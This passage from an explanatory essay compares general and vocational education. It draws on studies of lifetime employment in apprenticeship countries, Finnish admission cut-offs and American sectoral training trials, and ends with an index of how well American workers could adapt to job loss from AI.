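One study found that programming and negotiation build on general skills more than repairing does. Specialised skills that build on general ones tended to pay best, but most of the extra pay depended on having the general skills too. Across 70 million job moves, people tended to specialise further in these skills as their careers advanced.

This weakens the idea that schools must choose between general and specific skills. For many well-paid specialisms, the general skills come first, so a primary school that concentrates on reading and mathematics is also preparing future specialists. But as Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence describes what occupations require, not how people learned them. Employers might want programmers who write well because senior programmers write reports, not because writing helps people learn to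 program. The map also can't show whether general skills help a specialist whose field has disappeared.

### General and vocational schooling over a working life

If general education makes people more adaptable, its advantage over vocational education should grow as the skills they learned when young go out of date. In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (2015), Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues tested this with 1994–98 survey data on men aged 16 to 65 in 11 countries with large vocational systems. They counted academic secondary schooling and university degrees as general education, and programmes that prepare people for particular occupations as vocational.

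At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar men with a vocational one. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points every ten years:

*general advantage in employment* = −6.9 + 0.21 × (*age* − 16)

By this formula, the men with a general education catch up at age 49 and are 3.4 points ahead at 65. When Hanushek and colleagues also accounted for literacy scores, the crossover age rose to 54.

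Because the crossover comes so late, the formula implies that a man with a general education spends about ten months less in work between ages 16 and 65 than a man with a vocational one. Any financial advantage of a general education therefore has to come from higher pay.

The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many young people train as apprentices. It did not appear in the four countries with little vocational schooling, including the United States, though people there may not have known which label fitted their courses.

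Vocationally trained men might stop working earlier because their jobs wear them out, not because their skills are obsolete. To check, Hanushek and colleagues used a 2006 German survey of 118,604 men and excluded every occupation in which most workers often stand. Among the remaining men, the employment rate of those with a general education started 13.6 points below that of the vocationally trained, caught up at age 43 and was 11.5 points higher at 65. Physical strain therefore can't be the main reason vocationally trained men stop working earlier.

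They also studied 3,417 Austrian men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed in the 1980s, comparing them with similar men who had not. Over the next ten years, blue-collar workers under 50 recovered better than white-collar workers, and those over 50 recovered worse. The workers did not choose the closures, so differences in retirement preferences are a less likely explanation. But the records did not include education, so the researchers used white-collar work as a stand-in for general schooling. By the strictest definition, only about 13 percent of white-collar workers had a general education, so the comparison is mainly between kinds of job.

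Hanushek and colleagues estimated lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries to see whether the later gains outweigh the early losses, discounting future earnings by 3 percent a year. Estimated lifetime earnings were higher for men with a general education in Germany (by 24 percent) and Denmark (by 6 percent), but higher for men with a vocational education in Switzerland (by 8 percent). These figures use the average pay of each group, so they partly reflect differences between the men who chose each route.

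Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education paid less in Switzerland because per-person economic growth was slower there, averaging 1.1 percent a year between 1970 and 2000. That fits Nelson and Phelps's model, but three countries are a very small sample. Denmark and Germany grew at almost the same rate, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, yet the advantage of general education was four times as large in Germany as in Denmark.

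In the apprenticeship countries, men with a general education also became relatively more likely to receive job-related training as they got older. Broad schooling may have made them more adaptable by making later learning easier, or employers may have preferred to train office staff.

All these age comparisons assume that what happened to older men will happen to younger ones. A 60-year-old in the survey left secondary school in the early 1950s, and his apprenticeship may have been much narrower than a modern one. The younger men may also have differed in ability from the older men who took the same route. The researchers tested for this in several ways and found little sign of it, but could not rule it out.

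### The Finnish admission cut-offs

*Labor market returns to vocational secondary education* (Silliman and Virtanen, 2021) avoided most of these problems by comparing Finnish teenagers of the same age who had applied to the same schools. The study followed people who finished compulsory school between 1996 and 2000, usually at 16. Finnish applicants rank up to five programmes, and oversubscribed programmes admit those with the highest scores, based mainly on school grades. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical, so a later difference in their earnings is probably an effect of the programme.

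The simple averages closely resemble the pattern in the 11 countries. Students admitted to vocational programmes earned more at first, but those admitted to general programmes overtook them at about age 28. By age 33, the general group was earning 31,500 euros a year and the vocational group 27,500.

Comparing applicants near the cut-offs gives the opposite result. Going to a vocational school raised their annual income at 33 by about 1,800 euros, or 6 percent, and the advantage showed no sign of shrinking. In the published version, Silliman and Virtanen conclude that it lasts at least into the mid-thirties. Most of these applicants had put a general school first, so many of those who gained had missed out on their first choice. For the smaller group who had put a vocational school first, vocational schooling raised income by nearly 25 percent, mostly because they worked more months of the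 year.

The studies conflict more over pay than over employment. Hanushek and colleagues found that the employment advantage of vocational education reverses at around 50, and the Finnish data ended when the applicants were in their thirties, too early to show such a reversal. But Hanushek and colleagues also found that general education led to higher pay in Germany from about age 30, while the Finnish applicants near the cut-off still earned more at that age with vocational schooling.

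One likely reason is that the studies cover different people. Silliman and Virtanen could measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who had middling grades. Among all students, 60 percent of those admitted to general schools earned a higher education degree, compared with 15 percent of those admitted to vocational schools. Among borderline applicants, about 30 percent earned one whichever school they attended. General schooling may raise earnings mainly by leading to university, in which case it would help strong students but not borderline ones.

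The school systems also differ. The reversal in the international study was sharpest in countries that rely on apprenticeships. Finnish vocational students do most of their training in classrooms and study mathematics and languages alongside their trade, so their education is broader than training in a narrow trade.

Selection could also explain some of the disagreement, since abler students may choose general schools and would have earned more anyway. The Finnish averages reverse with age, but the reversal disappears among similar applicants. Selection is therefore a serious rival explanation for the international result, even though Hanushek and colleagues adjusted for literacy.

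There is also Finnish evidence on whether general schools teach broader abilities. Nearly all Finnish men do military service, and recruits take tests of reasoning and personality that predict their later success at work. In *Effect of Secondary Education on Cognitive and Non-cognitive Skills*, Ollikainen, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of men on either side of the admission cut-offs. They attribute the large average differences between the tracks to who attends them, not to what the schools teach. For borderline students, then, choosing the general track does not improve the abilities those tests measure.

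Silliman and Virtanen think the vocational advantage is unlikely to turn into a lifetime loss. By their calculations, that would happen only if the yearly gain immediately became a yearly loss of 2,000 euros that lasted until retirement, and people discounted later income by less than 5 percent a year. They add that vocational schooling did not lead people into jobs at greater risk of automation. But they measure risk by how routine the work is, and language models can now do many tasks that used to count as non-routine.

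The same applicants will turn 49 between about 2029 and 2033. Researchers could then use the Finnish records to check whether the late reversal appears among people who differed only by a few points on their school grades.

### Training for jobs in demand now

American charities have taken a more direct approach to present needs. They find out which jobs local employers are struggling to fill, and train low-income adults to do them. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised trials of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants in all. In each trial, chance decided which of the eligible applicants could enrol, so the two groups were alike at the start. The table shows how much more the people offered a place earned:

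| Trial | Main fields | Second year after entry | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programmes) | Computing, health care, manufacturing, construction | 29% | None beyond year 2 |
| WorkAdvance (four programmes) | Computing, health care, manufacturing, transport | 14% | 12% in about year 6 |
| Year Up | Computing, business, finance | 38% | 34% in year 5 |
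| Project Quest | Health care | Small loss, as many were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

These are unusually large and lasting effects for American training programmes, whose benefits have often faded. They came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance, for example, raised the share of people working in the chosen fields from 21 to 45 percent.

The choice of field mattered a great deal in WorkAdvance. Per Scholas, a New York charity that trains people in computing, raised earnings by 26 percent. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up and had almost no effect on earnings. Its trainees moved into those fields, but the pay there was not much better than elsewhere. Anyone could have learned that from wage figures at the time, without a forecast.

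Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and its trainees earned $28,661 more over five years. The course lasted 15 weeks and the return came quickly, so demand for the skills needed to last only a year or two for the course to pay for itself. Each student could safely specialise because Per Scholas could change what it taught. In the early 2000s it trained people to repair and refurbish computers, and by the 2010s it taught a wider range of computing skills.

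The gains from the programmes lasted between five and eleven years in the trials that followed people that long. If the programmes had only helped people into occupations with a temporary shortage, the gains should have faded as others trained for the same work. Katz and colleagues think a better explanation is that employers provide too little training in skills that rival firms also want, because a trained worker can leave.

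The trials support adding a trade to a general education more than they support replacing general education with trade training. Nearly all the participants had already finished high school or an equivalent, and some programmes required reading and mathematics at up to tenth-grade level. The programmes also taught general working habits and helped people find jobs. None of the trials had a group that took a general course instead, so they don't show that specific training works better than general education.

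The programmes also screened applicants, who had to attend interviews and sometimes pass a drug test. This would have put off less motivated people, so a government that opened the same courses to everyone should expect smaller gains. Some trainees may also have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job-hunting displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high but not where workers were scarce.

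### Who could cope with losing a job to AI?

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI with a measure of how well workers would manage if they lost their jobs. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations and gives equal weight to four things:

- the savings a typical worker could draw on quickly;
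- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations;
- how densely employment is concentrated where the workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

They found that the workers most exposed to AI are generally better placed to adapt than others. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all the workers covered, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them have clerical jobs. The 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants rank above only 14 percent of workers on this measure. Web designers are more exposed to AI than secretaries but rank at the very top for adaptive capacity.

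The ranking may be too kind to the web designers. To measure how transferable an occupation's skills are, Manning and Aguirre average its similarity to all other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones:

*transferability* = Σ (*jobs* × *similarity* × (1 + *projected growth*)) / Σ (*jobs* × (1 + *projected growth*))

The growth figures are Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, but errors in them hardly affect the result. An occupation projected to grow by 10 percent gets a weight of 1.1, and one projected to shrink by 10 percent gets 0.9. The larger problem is that AI may affect similar occupations at the same time. A web designer's skills are useful in other computing and marketing jobs, but many of those jobs are also highly exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that skills that transfer well today might not if AI made them redundant in many occupations at once.

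Evidence from past job losses only partly supports the idea that education protects workers. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. They also cite a Swedish study in which the more educated lost less. Graduates may lose more even if they adapt well, because their wages were higher to begin with. The evidence on transferable skills fits the case for general training better. In one study, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller.

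Savings are the part of the index most closely associated with exposure to AI, and they have little to do with how fast someone learns. Displaced workers with savings can search longer and turn down a poor job. For a secretary without savings, a living allowance during retraining could help more than anything a school might have taught thirty years earlier.
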